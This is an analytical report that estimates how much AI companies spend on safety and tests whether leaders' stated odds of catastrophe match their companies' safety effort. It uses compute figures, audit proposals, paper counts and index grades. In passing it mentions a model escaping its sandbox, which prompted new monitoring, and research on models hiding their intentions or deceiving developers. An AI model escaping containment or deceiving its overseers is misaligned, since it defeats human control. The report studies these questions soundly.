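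Epoch AI has broken down AI companies' costs in more detail than most. It analysed Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. Its categories are computing power for research, computing power for customers, staff, and everything else. Safety spending could fall under any of them. For Anthropic, Epoch AI could not separate the last two categories, which together came to $2.9 billion.

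Anthropic (2026) has also begun to publish an annual *Public Benefit Report* on its progress towards its charter. The first goal Anthropic sets itself is to solve the technical problems of AI safety, so the report would be a natural place for a yearly figure on resources for safety.

Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as the cost of the company's R&D compute. By a rough calculation, Anthropic's 6% comes to about $250 million.

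This is only an illustration, because it applies a share from one week of July 2026 to spending from the year before. The $4.1 billion is also a second-hand figure, which Epoch AI took from reporting in *The Information*. The result leaves out salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety research if that research uses relatively few chips.

Applying the 6% share to more recent spending gives a much larger amount. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If 60% of that went to research, as in 2025, 6% of the research portion would be about $360 million in three months, or more than $1.4 billion a year. The 6% share may have been higher or lower in 2025.

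When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation committed a total of $25 billion to health and curing diseases, and to what it calls AI resilience. By this it means defences that help society cope with powerful AI, much as cybersecurity helps it cope with the internet.

This commitment is separate from OpenAI's research spending. The foundation gave no deadline and no split between the two causes, so nobody can work out an annual figure for resilience. It can pay for the work out of its large shareholding in OpenAI, so the company's capability researchers don't have to give up any chips. Much of the resilience work would also take place outside OpenAI. For example, a better early-warning system for new diseases would make the world safer from misuse of AI, but it wouldn't help OpenAI control its own models.

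If half of the $25 billion went to resilience over ten years, that would be $1.25 billion a year, five times the $250 million estimate for Anthropic. Counting that money in OpenAI's safety budget would make OpenAI look like the biggest spender of the five companies, even though its own safety researchers might still be short of chips.

The commitment could still be evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe, since largely the same people run both organisations. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If these directors spend heavily on resilience, they presumably think the danger is real. But the foundation has to spend this money on charitable purposes anyway, so giving it away is an easier decision than slowing down the next model.

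### What counts as safety

Every figure so far depends on what the company counts as safety work, and training a model to follow instructions is the standard example of work that is hard to classify. The main technique for this began as safety research. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, published a way to teach an AI system a goal that nobody could write down precisely. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one they preferred. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the system learned to earn high scores from that model. With about 900 of these comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

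The researchers hoped the method would help AI systems pursue what people want. OpenAI later used it to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT. The method counts as safety research if judged by its original purpose, but it also led to the product that started the commercial race. A company that spends $100 million on it today could plausibly count all or none of the money as safety spending.

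The definition of safety work can change which company ranks higher. Suppose lab A puts 6% of its R&D compute into work that only improves safety and 10% into work that improves both safety and capability, while lab B puts in 4% and 20%. A ranks higher under a narrow definition that counts only the first kind of work, by 6% to 4%, but B ranks higher under a broad definition that counts both, by 24% to 16%. Anthropic used a narrow definition in its own estimate, so a competitor that used a broad one could report a higher share even if it put a smaller share into work that only improves safety.

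Most instruction training is not a costly signal of what leaders believe, because no chatbot would sell without it, but research on whether a future model might hide its intentions from its developers mostly is. Nobody can observe what a company would have done under a different leader, so any practical rule for deciding which work counts has to rely on what the work is and what it produces.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield propose a rule for deciding what counts as capability work. They want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and they assume that companies will relabel their work to get around the limit. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does as capability work, because they want companies to remain free to use their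 other chips for safety and to give outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

They exempt narrow categories of safety research and product development, and count doubtful cases as capability work, because they think it is worse to exempt something that speeds up AI than to restrict something harmless. They don't worry much about how to classify work that uses little computing power.

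These choices make sense for a speed limit but distort a measure of safety effort. Some real safety research will count as capability work, so the rule will miss part of what a company does on safety. Work that isn't about capability also isn't necessarily about safety. A new payment page, for example, is about neither. Ignoring small projects would be a serious omission because good safety research may need many people and few chips. A count designed for pacing would still be useful for comparing the five companies if they all used the same one.

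### Audited disclosures

Even with a common definition, companies could misreport their figures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they use their chips and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo set up after leaving OpenAI, presents this as a first step towards slowing AI down. Rules about training or internal use are hard to enforce while a company can break them on chips that nobody is monitoring.

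Lifland thinks the auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that there are no others. The second is harder. A company could report that 10% of its computing power went to safety but leave a rented data centre used for capability research out of the total.

Under the reporting system described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company would log every job that runs on its chips, including how long it took, the type of chip, who started it, and the code and data it used. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since newer chips do more computation per hour. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories, and the company would estimate how much of its capacity was idle. It might publish the results every two weeks.

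They illustrate this with an invented company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 4% for other research, 4% for safeguard classifiers and most of the rest for customers. The other research comes to 5.9% of R&D compute, very close to Anthropic's estimate for safety. Adding the classifiers to both the other research and the R&D total would raise the share to 11%. If companies published all the categories separately, readers could calculate the share themselves instead of relying on each company's choice of what to include.

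The reports would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company hadn't counted as capability research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the computing power not counted as capability research should have been, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If a fiftieth should have been, the chance would fall to about 45%. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which a company could write to sound harmless.

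Dean and Larsen want companies to face a penalty for lying in the reports. A company could first include the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish, and later move them into its financial disclosures, where false statements can bring serious liability. Chief executives would then have a strong reason to make sure the figures for safety's share were right before signing them, and some might learn for the first time how little computing power their safety teams receive.

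They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean six percentage points of all computing power, audits could easily confirm that a company had cut capability research from two-thirds of its total to a fifth, as pacing might require, but could not reliably distinguish a company that gives 4% to safety from one that gives 6%.

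## Research output and outside grades as substitutes for spending figures

In its survey for the Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies how many of their full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey without giving a number, and xAI did not return it. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, reporting ten or more.

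Outsiders lack budget and headcount figures, so they mostly use the safety research a company publishes and the grades experts give it as proxies for safety spending. Neither measures spending directly. A company can publish a lot of cheap research, and it can earn a decent grade by being open about a modest safety effort.

### Safety's share of published research

A company that gives safety more people and chips should normally publish more about it. Finke (January 2026) used this idea to test the reputations of three companies in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* The sample was 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke left out Meta and xAI, partly because neither keeps a similarly tidy list of its research.

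Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title at 55% counted as safety work and one at 45% did not. Finke fitted a trend line to these answers for each company to estimate what share of its output was about safety at each date. The method assumes that the share changes gradually, so posts from nearby months can fill in for months with few posts.

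Anthropic's safety share fell clearly over the period, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. These trends did not match the companies' reputations. According to Finke, people who work on AI safety usually rank Anthropic first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for second, and Meta and xAI further back. Finke concluded that someone who looked only at recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equal, and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from around 2023.

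Finke plots the shares as curves instead of giving one percentage per company, and the samples are too small for much more precision. Anthropic's 86 posts over five years come to about 17 a year. If half of its work was about safety, the share in any one year's posts could easily fall anywhere from 30% to 70% by chance. Even the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do.

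In a version posted on the forum LessWrong, Finke says the study accurately measures something with a dubious connection to the real question. Posts on a company's website aren't equivalent to papers in Google DeepMind's index, and OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. Finke thinks that, of the three companies' shares, Google DeepMind's is closest to how researchers spend their time. Finke suggests that a better study would count preprints and weight them by the number of authors.

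Finke also passes on reports from acquaintances who do safety research at Google DeepMind, who seem to have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish. The proxy is meant to detect a shortage of resources, but a publication ban would lower the count just as much without any cut in spending.

The fall at Anthropic could also have happened without any cut in safety work, if the people who build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, started posting more. Suppose a lab runs 100 projects a year, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the others. Safety is then 10% of its projects but 47% of its publications. If the lab does the same work the next year but publishes 18 of the others, safety falls to 31% of its publications.

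One commenter on Finke's post said that frontier labs rarely publish work that improves their best models, and that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers the share of its output that is about safety. Another noticed that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had missed. Including that blog would raise Anthropic's safety share, and would make the decline in that share smaller if Anthropic moved more of its safety posts there over time.

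### The number of safety papers

The Future of Life Institute counts safety papers but doesn't calculate their share of all research. Zach Stein-Perlman compiled most of its list of papers for AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors the companies, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as research on models' inner workings and tests for dangerous abilities, and leaves out research on capabilities and on chatbots' factual mistakes.

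| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026 (to May) | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 28 | 40 | 9 | 0 |

Google DeepMind published the most in 2023, and OpenAI led by one paper in 2024. Anthropic has led since, and in 2025 it published slightly more than the other four combined.

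Anthropic's count nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Finke found that safety research fell as a share of its output. Both can be true if the rest of its output grew faster. OpenAI's share rose in Finke's study, but its count on the institute's list fell from 12 papers to 9. A share would be the better measure if companies published a representative sample of their work. They don't, so Anthropic's falling share is weak evidence that its priorities changed.

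Papers also come out months after the research, so a team's output can peak just as the company closes the team. OpenAI had 12 papers on the list in 2024, its highest yearly count, and disbanded its Superalignment team that same year. Other safety work, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, may never produce a paper.

The totals are also not adjusted for company size. Google DeepMind has 33 papers on the institute's list for 2023 to 2025. If all of them are in the publications index that Finke used, they make up about 14% of its 233 papers. A paper that took two people a month also counts the same as one that took twenty people a year.

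Citations give some idea of how much research matters to others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used an OpenAI model to help identify papers on safety and reliability, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for such work than any of the major American academic institutions it tracked. The three labs' safety research is evidently more than publicity. But the labs attract citations partly because they are famous, and reliability research includes a good deal of ordinary work on product quality.

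### Support for outside researchers

Grants to outside researchers are closer to a spending figure, because some of the amounts are public. The Future of Life Institute records three kinds of support for these researchers: mentoring, funding, and model access beyond what ordinary customers get.

Anthropic's fellowship pays people to do safety research for four months with mentors from its staff. The company also gives outside safety researchers credit for using its models, usually $1,000 each. OpenAI offers similar credits, and in February 2026 it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, according to a third-party grants site. All three companies provide mentors for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers.

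The institute found no mentoring or grants programme at Meta, but Meta did let outside evaluators test versions of its Muse Spark model before release. The institute found no support of any kind at xAI.

These sums are small, since even $15 million is only 6% of the $250 million that Anthropic's safety computing might have cost in 2025, by the rough calculation above. A company that cared only about its reputation could easily spend this much, so the sums are weak evidence of what its leaders believe. The absence of a programme is more informative, because Meta and SpaceX could each easily afford a $10 million fund, so money can't be the reason they lack one.

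The OpenAI Foundation could substantially increase this funding. In its survey answers, OpenAI said the foundation had promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion of its $25 billion commitment within twelve months. One focus is AI resilience, which includes independent testing and basic safety research. If 5% of the $1 billion went to outside safety research, that would be $50 million, more than three times the most that Google DeepMind's fund distributes in a year. OpenAI has not said what percentage will go to such research.

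### How the index produces a grade

Finke calls the *AI Safety Index* a much better version of the publication study. The index covers all five companies and far more than their papers, but most of it isn't about the resources they put into safety.

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers, most of them academics, then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall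 score.

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Answered survey | Summer 2026 score | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | Yes | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | Yes | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | Yes | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | No | 1.32 | Yes |
| xAI | 1.17 | Yes | 0.65 | No |

Safety research and support for outside researchers are two of the four indicators for existential safety. The others are the company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control and its monitoring of the AI it uses internally. If reviewers weighted the four equally, research and outside support would together make up only a twelfth of the overall score. A company that raised its existential-safety grade from D+ to B would gain 0.28 points overall, less than the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

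The existential-safety grade is a better proxy than the overall score for the resources a company puts into safety. In Summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta and xAI an F. The reviewers found that none of the top three had an explicit safety strategy, and rated them above the others only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers. But the grades are so low and so close together that they barely distinguish among the top three or between Meta and xAI.

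### Why a good grade may not mean more spending

The institute relies mainly on what companies make public, and it admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of them is whether the company answered the survey. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the rise in participation "shows that they care". That may be true, but answering 35 questions takes a large company almost no effort.

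The results for Meta and xAI show how much disclosure can affect a company's grade. Of the two, only xAI answered the survey for the Winter 2025 edition, and it finished just ahead. Six months later, only Meta answered, and it finished well ahead.

Part of Meta's improvement between the Future of Life Institute's winter and summer editions came from its whistleblowing rules. The institute scores these rules out of 10 and gives zero wherever it has no information. Meta's average whistleblowing score rose from 2.2 to 4.7, and its score for protections specific to AI safety rose from 0 to 8. Meta may have improved its rules in those months, but it had also just described them to the institute for the first time, which could have raised its scores even if the rules hadn't changed.

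About three-quarters of the fall in xAI's letter grades came from governance, which went from D to F, and information sharing, which went from C to D. Its existential-safety grade was an F both times, so the lower score is not evidence that xAI cut its safety research. The missing survey was not the whole reason for the fall either. The institute reused xAI's earlier answers about whistleblowing, and that score stayed at 1.0. Reviewers also found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous abilities, which they could have criticised with or without a survey response.

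Between the two editions, the institute also added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, and the panel lost two reviewers and gained one. The winter edition's evidence on outside support included an old xAI model that anyone can download, which the summer edition doesn't mention. Small gaps between companies therefore mean little. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have closed the winter gap of 0.07 between xAI and Meta by raising one grade by two letters.

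Mistral, a French company that came last in the summer edition, told Axios that the index's approach penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The same objection could apply to Meta, which has released many open-weight models. But even if the objection is right, it concerns how the index rates openness, and it isn't evidence that Meta spends more on safety than its grade implies.

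### When the grade already includes the odds

One of the information-sharing indicators assesses how openly a company's leaders talk about catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers evidence for it that includes Amodei's estimate of 25% and Musk's of 10% to 20%. A chief executive can therefore raise the company's grade by stating high odds, without spending anything on safety. If grades rose with stated odds, some of the correlation would come from counting the same statements twice.

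With equal weights, going from an F to an A on that one indicator would directly add only about 0.07 to the overall score. Dropping the information sharing domain altogether doesn't change the companies' order either. Their average grades in the other five domains are 2.40 for Anthropic, 1.98 for OpenAI, 1.80 for Google DeepMind, 1.00 for Meta and 0.34 for xAI.

The influence of reputation is harder to remove from the grades because it could affect every domain. Axios reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed, and their companies hold the top three places. A worried reviewer might grade a company more generously because its leader is worried too, or more harshly because its leader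 predicts disaster and keeps building.

The reviewers don't seem easily won over. They gave xAI a failing grade despite Musk's warnings, and they criticised Anthropic for weakening its pause commitment even though they ranked it first. Still, their overall ranking almost exactly matches the reputations Finke described, so either the reputations are accurate or the reviewers share them.

The paper counts help a little here, because a company needs more than a good reputation to publish 46 safety papers. Like the grades, they show Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind doing much more than Meta and xAI. They differ from the grades on second place, where Google DeepMind's 40 papers put it well ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic comes first or ties for first on every measure.

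| Proxy | Order, from most safety effort to least |
|---|---|
| Safety's share of publications, latest trend (Finke) | Anthropic and OpenAI about level, Google DeepMind (Meta and xAI not covered) |
| Number of safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| Support for outside researchers | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind about level, Meta, xAI |
| Existential-safety grade, Summer 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI tied, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI tied |
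| Overall index score, Winter 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta |
| Overall index score, Summer 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |

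## Whether the order of the odds matches the order of the effort

The order of the odds matches the order of the effort only weakly. The rank correlation between the leaders' stated odds and their companies' Summer 2026 index scores is 0.3. Two unrelated orderings of five companies would agree at least that well about a third of the time. Leaving out xAI raises the correlation to 0.8, but leaving out Anthropic instead lowers it to −0.4. These correlations are this report's own calculations from the rankings already given.

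### The calculation

Safety's share of R&D compute would be the best measure of effort, but only Anthropic has published its share. The base case therefore uses the overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. Those scores depend more on testing, governance and disclosure than on spending, but they cover all five companies, and no two companies have the same score.

Spearman's formula is

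*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here *n* is the number of companies, *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. Because the differences are squared, a company whose ranks differ by three adds as much to the sum as nine companies whose ranks differ by one. For five companies, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120. If one order were the exact reverse of the other, Σ*d*² would be 40 and *ρ* would be 1 − (6 × 40)/120 = −1.

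| Company | Rank by stated odds | Rank by index score | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 14) / 120 = 0.3.

Most of the mismatch between the two rankings comes from xAI, which does far less on safety than you would expect from Musk's odds. Most of the rest comes from OpenAI, which does more than you would expect from Altman's "very low" odds. Musk and Amodei are the only two leaders who have given a number, and their companies are at opposite ends of the effort ranking.

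Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders, and 41 of those give a correlation of 0.3 or more. If every order were equally likely, the chance of a correlation that high would be 34%.

Dropping the index's information-sharing domain, which gives some credit for talking openly about catastrophe, leaves the correlation at 0.3.

### Other defensible rankings

Several of the base-case choices could reasonably have been different. The last column of this table shows how many of the 120 possible orderings would match the odds at least as well.

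| Order of stated odds | Measure of effort | Σ*d*² | Correlation | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Summer 2026 index | 14 | 0.3 | 41 |
| Base case | Winter 2025 index | 8 | 0.6 | 21 |
| Base case | Number of safety papers | 12 | 0.4 | 31 |
| OpenAI above Google DeepMind | Summer 2026 index | 12 | 0.4 | 31 |
| OpenAI above Google DeepMind | Winter 2025 index | 6 | 0.7 | 14 |
| OpenAI above Google DeepMind | Number of safety papers | 14 | 0.3 | 41 |
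| xAI first | Summer 2026 index | 22 | −0.1 | 73 |
| Meta third, using Wang's words | Summer 2026 index | 20 | 0.0 | 63 |
| Google DeepMind second, using Pichai's words | Summer 2026 index | 10 | 0.5 | 27 |
| OpenAI first, using Christiano's odds | Summer 2026 index | 8 | 0.6 | 21 |

The correlation is twice as high with the winter grades as with the summer ones, though only xAI and Meta change places between the two rankings. Both companies had poor grades, and xAI led by only 0.07 points in the winter, so half of the winter correlation depends on that gap.

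The winter grades do have an advantage in timing, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for them on November 8, 2025, less than two months after Amodei put the odds at 25%. At that point, Altman had recently said that his p(doom) was big enough to take seriously and had not yet called the odds "very low", so there is a good case for ranking him level with or above Hassabis. The correlation for late 2025 is between 0.6 and 0.7, depending on which of those ranks he gets.

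OpenAI has a better grade in the index than Google DeepMind but fewer papers, so swapping the two in the odds order improves the match with the index and worsens the match with the paper counts. The evidence on effort is therefore no basis for choosing between the two odds orders, and using it that way would be circular anyway.

Using other speakers makes a bigger difference. Christiano has given new odds since joining OpenAI's board. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, people will no longer be living normally because misaligned AI has left them dead, enslaved or suffering from the collateral damage. He also said that building AI as fast as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip. Amodei's 25% has no deadline, so Christiano is probably the more worried of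 the two, which would put OpenAI first.

A correlation of 0.6 based on Christiano's odds is hard to interpret. He joined the board in September 2026, three months after the institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer edition, so his beliefs cannot have produced OpenAI's grade. He is also only one of several directors.

Pichai is a more reasonable substitute, because he has had more power over Google DeepMind's resources than Hassabis throughout. But Axios reports that he argues humanity becomes more likely to rally against the risk as it rises. A leader who expects that might see less need to spend his company's money on safety. Ranking his "pretty high" above Musk's 10% is also a guess.

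The correlation disappears or turns slightly negative in two plausible cases. Musk would rank first if losing control to AI counted as doom, and Meta would rank third if Wang spoke for the company instead of Zuckerberg. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) described Zuckerberg and LeCun as offering the strongest counternarrative to existential risk among the major companies. That supports Meta's last place, though LeCun has since left Meta.

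Finke's study of publications, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, ranks Anthropic and OpenAI about equal and Google DeepMind third. It doesn't cover the other two companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI are exactly tied, the correlation with the base odds order is zero. It would be 0.5 if Anthropic were slightly ahead and −0.5 if OpenAI were. With only three companies, the correlation depends on the difference between these two, which Finke's data are too limited to measure.

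### How little five companies can prove

Researchers often call a result statistically significant if there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce one at least as extreme. A two-sided test counts extremes in both directions, which is appropriate here because the correlation could have been negative.

Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, of which one matches the order of the odds exactly and one reverses it exactly. The probability of getting either by chance is 2/120, or 1.7%, so either result would pass the test. The next highest correlation is 0.9, which occurs when one pair of neighbours is swapped. Five rankings have a correlation of 0.9 or more and five have −0.9 or less, so the probability of a result at least that strong is 10/120, or 8.3%, and a ranking with just one such swap would fail.

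A failed test is therefore very weak evidence that stated odds and effort are unrelated. Even if the true relationship were strong but imperfect, a test of five companies would usually miss it. A correlation of 0.3 would need about 44 companies to pass the test, and one of 0.6 would need about 12. Fewer than 44 companies are building frontier AI, and perhaps fewer than 12.

The index covers other developers, and adding even one can change the correlation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the leaders of Mistral, which got the lowest summer score, consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. If Mistral were the sixth company and came last on both measures, the correlation would double to 0.6. If its leaders ranked just above Zuckerberg on stated odds and the company was still last on safety, it would be about 0.5.

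But adding only Mistral would mean choosing a company that fits the pattern, and Z.ai fits it less well. The winter edition listed Z.ai's leaders among those who had begun to speak more explicitly about existential risk, yet the company's summer score was below Meta's. Adding Z.ai instead of Mistral would leave the correlation at about 0.3 if its leaders ranked just above Zuckerberg, and would bring the correlation close to zero if they ranked just below Musk.

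Another problem is that many different rankings are defensible. Trying ten versions and reporting only the best gives ten chances to find a high correlation, so the 12% chance given for the best result in the table, 0.7, understates how easily it could arise by luck. The versions also share most of their data, so several positive correlations don't count as independent confirmations.

### Whether to leave out xAI

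Without xAI, the other four companies are in the same order on both measures, except that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are swapped. Each is off by one rank, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The two orders match exactly if OpenAI is placed above Google DeepMind in the odds order, or if the base odds order is kept and effort is measured by paper counts.

It is tempting to conclude that stated odds predict safety effort everywhere except at Musk's company. But any of the five could be left out, and the results are very different:

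| Company left out | Correlation among the other four |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0.4 |
| Meta | 0.2 |
| Anthropic | −0.4 |

Including Anthropic makes the result positive about as much as including xAI makes it weak. One could treat Anthropic as an exception because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and set up an unusual company. Leaving it out would help a case that the leaders' words mean nothing, and would be about as reasonable as leaving out xAI.

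xAI's low rank is one of the more reliable facts in the comparison, though its exact distance from Meta is less certain. xAI also comes last on safety papers and on support for outside researchers, and the summer reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The missing survey lowered its summer score, which is a reason to leave it out, but the winter score avoids that problem and gives 0.6 with all five companies included.

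Another argument for excluding Musk is that he took his figure from Hinton and has perhaps never thought about the odds carefully enough for them to guide a budget. This may well be true, but it would mean that his stated odds don't reflect a firm belief, which is one of the things the comparison is supposed to test. If leaders whose actions don't match their words were excluded for that reason, the remaining leaders would always look sincere.

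An exclusion rule chosen before anyone had seen the rankings would probably have kept xAI. The best reason to exclude a company is that its leader's beliefs can't influence its budget, and this applies less to xAI than to any of the others. Google DeepMind would be the obvious company to exclude, and without it the correlation is 0.4.

So 0.3 is the fairer headline figure, and 0.8 is useful mainly for showing where the two orders disagree. Excluding xAI also makes statistical significance at the 5% level impossible. Four companies can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance 2 times in 24, or 8.3%.

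### Comparing each company with its own past

Companies differ in many ways unrelated to their leaders' beliefs, such as who funds them and how freely they publish. Comparing a company with its own past removes the effect of differences that stay constant. Suppose a company's publishing habits always make safety's share of its work look 10 percentage points larger than it is. If the true share rises from 5% to 8%, the measured share rises from 15% to 18%, so the three-point increase is correct even though both measured shares are too high.

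Comparing the changes at two companies also removes the effect of anything that affects both equally, such as more capable models needing more testing. Anthropic and OpenAI are the best pair because their leaders' statements went in different directions. The odds Amodei stated were steady or slightly higher between 2023 and 2025. Altman went from "lights-out for all of us", in an early 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), to "very low" in July 2026. The size of the fall is uncertain because his first remark gave no probability.

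If stated odds drive safety effort, it should have grown more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's stated odds | Steady or slightly higher | Lower |
| Safety papers in 2023 | 7 | 2 |
| Safety papers in 2025 | 20 | 9 |
| Safety's share of publications | Falling | Rising |
| Winter 2025 index score | 2.67 | 2.31 |
| Summer 2026 index score | 2.66 | 2.28 |

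Anthropic added 13 papers a year and OpenAI added 7, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI's count grew faster proportionally, by a factor of 4.5 compared with less than 3 for Anthropic. In Finke's data, safety's share of publications also went against the theory, falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI.

Both companies' existential-safety grades on the index rose from D to D+, and their overall scores fell by 0.01 and 0.03. Those drops are far too small to be meaningful, given that the indicators and the panel also changed.

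OpenAI seems to have given safety fewer resources when Altman sounded more worried. A few months after his "lights-out" interview, the company promised its Superalignment team an amount of computing power that matched his language, but it reportedly delivered only a small part of it. OpenAI announced its costly new monitoring in August 2026, just after he had called the odds "very low". The monitoring followed a model's escape from its sandbox, so it looks more like a response to that incident than to a change in Altman's odds.

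His statements became more serious only afterwards. In September he told Shontell that a stock-market listing would be "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen until 2027. Delaying a listing has a cost, but it doesn't give safety researchers more chips.

Anthropic's clearest change also came in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company's 6% estimate and the latest index both predate that call, so neither can reflect a response to it. The six-week training delay is consistent with a response. But Anthropic had loosened its pause commitments in February 2026, five months after Amodei gave the 25% figure, and nothing suggests he had become less worried in between.

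The other three companies provide little evidence. Hassabis's wording became slightly stronger between 2024 and 2025, while Google DeepMind's yearly count of safety papers fell. Musk's stated odds barely moved for most of the period and xAI's paper count stayed at zero, so there was too little change to test for a link. Meta's score rose by 0.22 between the two editions, but there was no sign that Zuckerberg had become more worried.

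Comparing a company with its own past can't account for differences that change over time, and much changed at these companies. Anthropic, for example, grew rapidly and used AI for more of its research. According to IT之家, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A team with that much help could publish more papers without adding people, so a paper no longer represents the same amount of human effort as it did in 2023.

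The two companies' safety efforts aren't independent of each other either. When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the difference in their number of safety researchers shifted by two in Anthropic's favor, because OpenAI lost one and Anthropic gained one. That could have happened without either chief executive changing his mind about the odds.

Safety work can also influence the odds a leader states. A leader might reasonably lower their odds if their safety researchers make good progress, or raise them if the researchers discover that a model has been deceiving them. In the first case, more safety work would go with lower odds even though the leader was sincere. Altman could say this happened at OpenAI, though he would have to explain why the company closed so many of its safety teams during that time.

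The regular, audited reports on computing power that Lifland proposes would give a much better record of effort than papers do. But the comparison also needs the leaders' current odds, and Amodei hasn't updated his since September 2025, while Altman has never given any.

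## What a positive, absent or reversed correlation would say about sincerity

A correlation of 0.3 between the leaders' stated odds of catastrophe and their companies' safety effort should barely change anyone's opinion of whether the leaders are sincere, because it could easily arise if they were sincere or if they only wanted publicity. A strong correlation in either direction would be more informative, but it would still have several explanations.

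### How far one result should move an opinion

The leaders may be sincere and free to act, sincere but constrained, or seeking publicity, in which case their statements have nothing to do with their budgets. A result supports one of these explanations only if it was more likely under that explanation than under the others.

Bayes' rule quantifies this comparison. The probability of an explanation after seeing the result is its prior probability times the chance of the result under that explanation, divided by the sum of these products for all three explanations.

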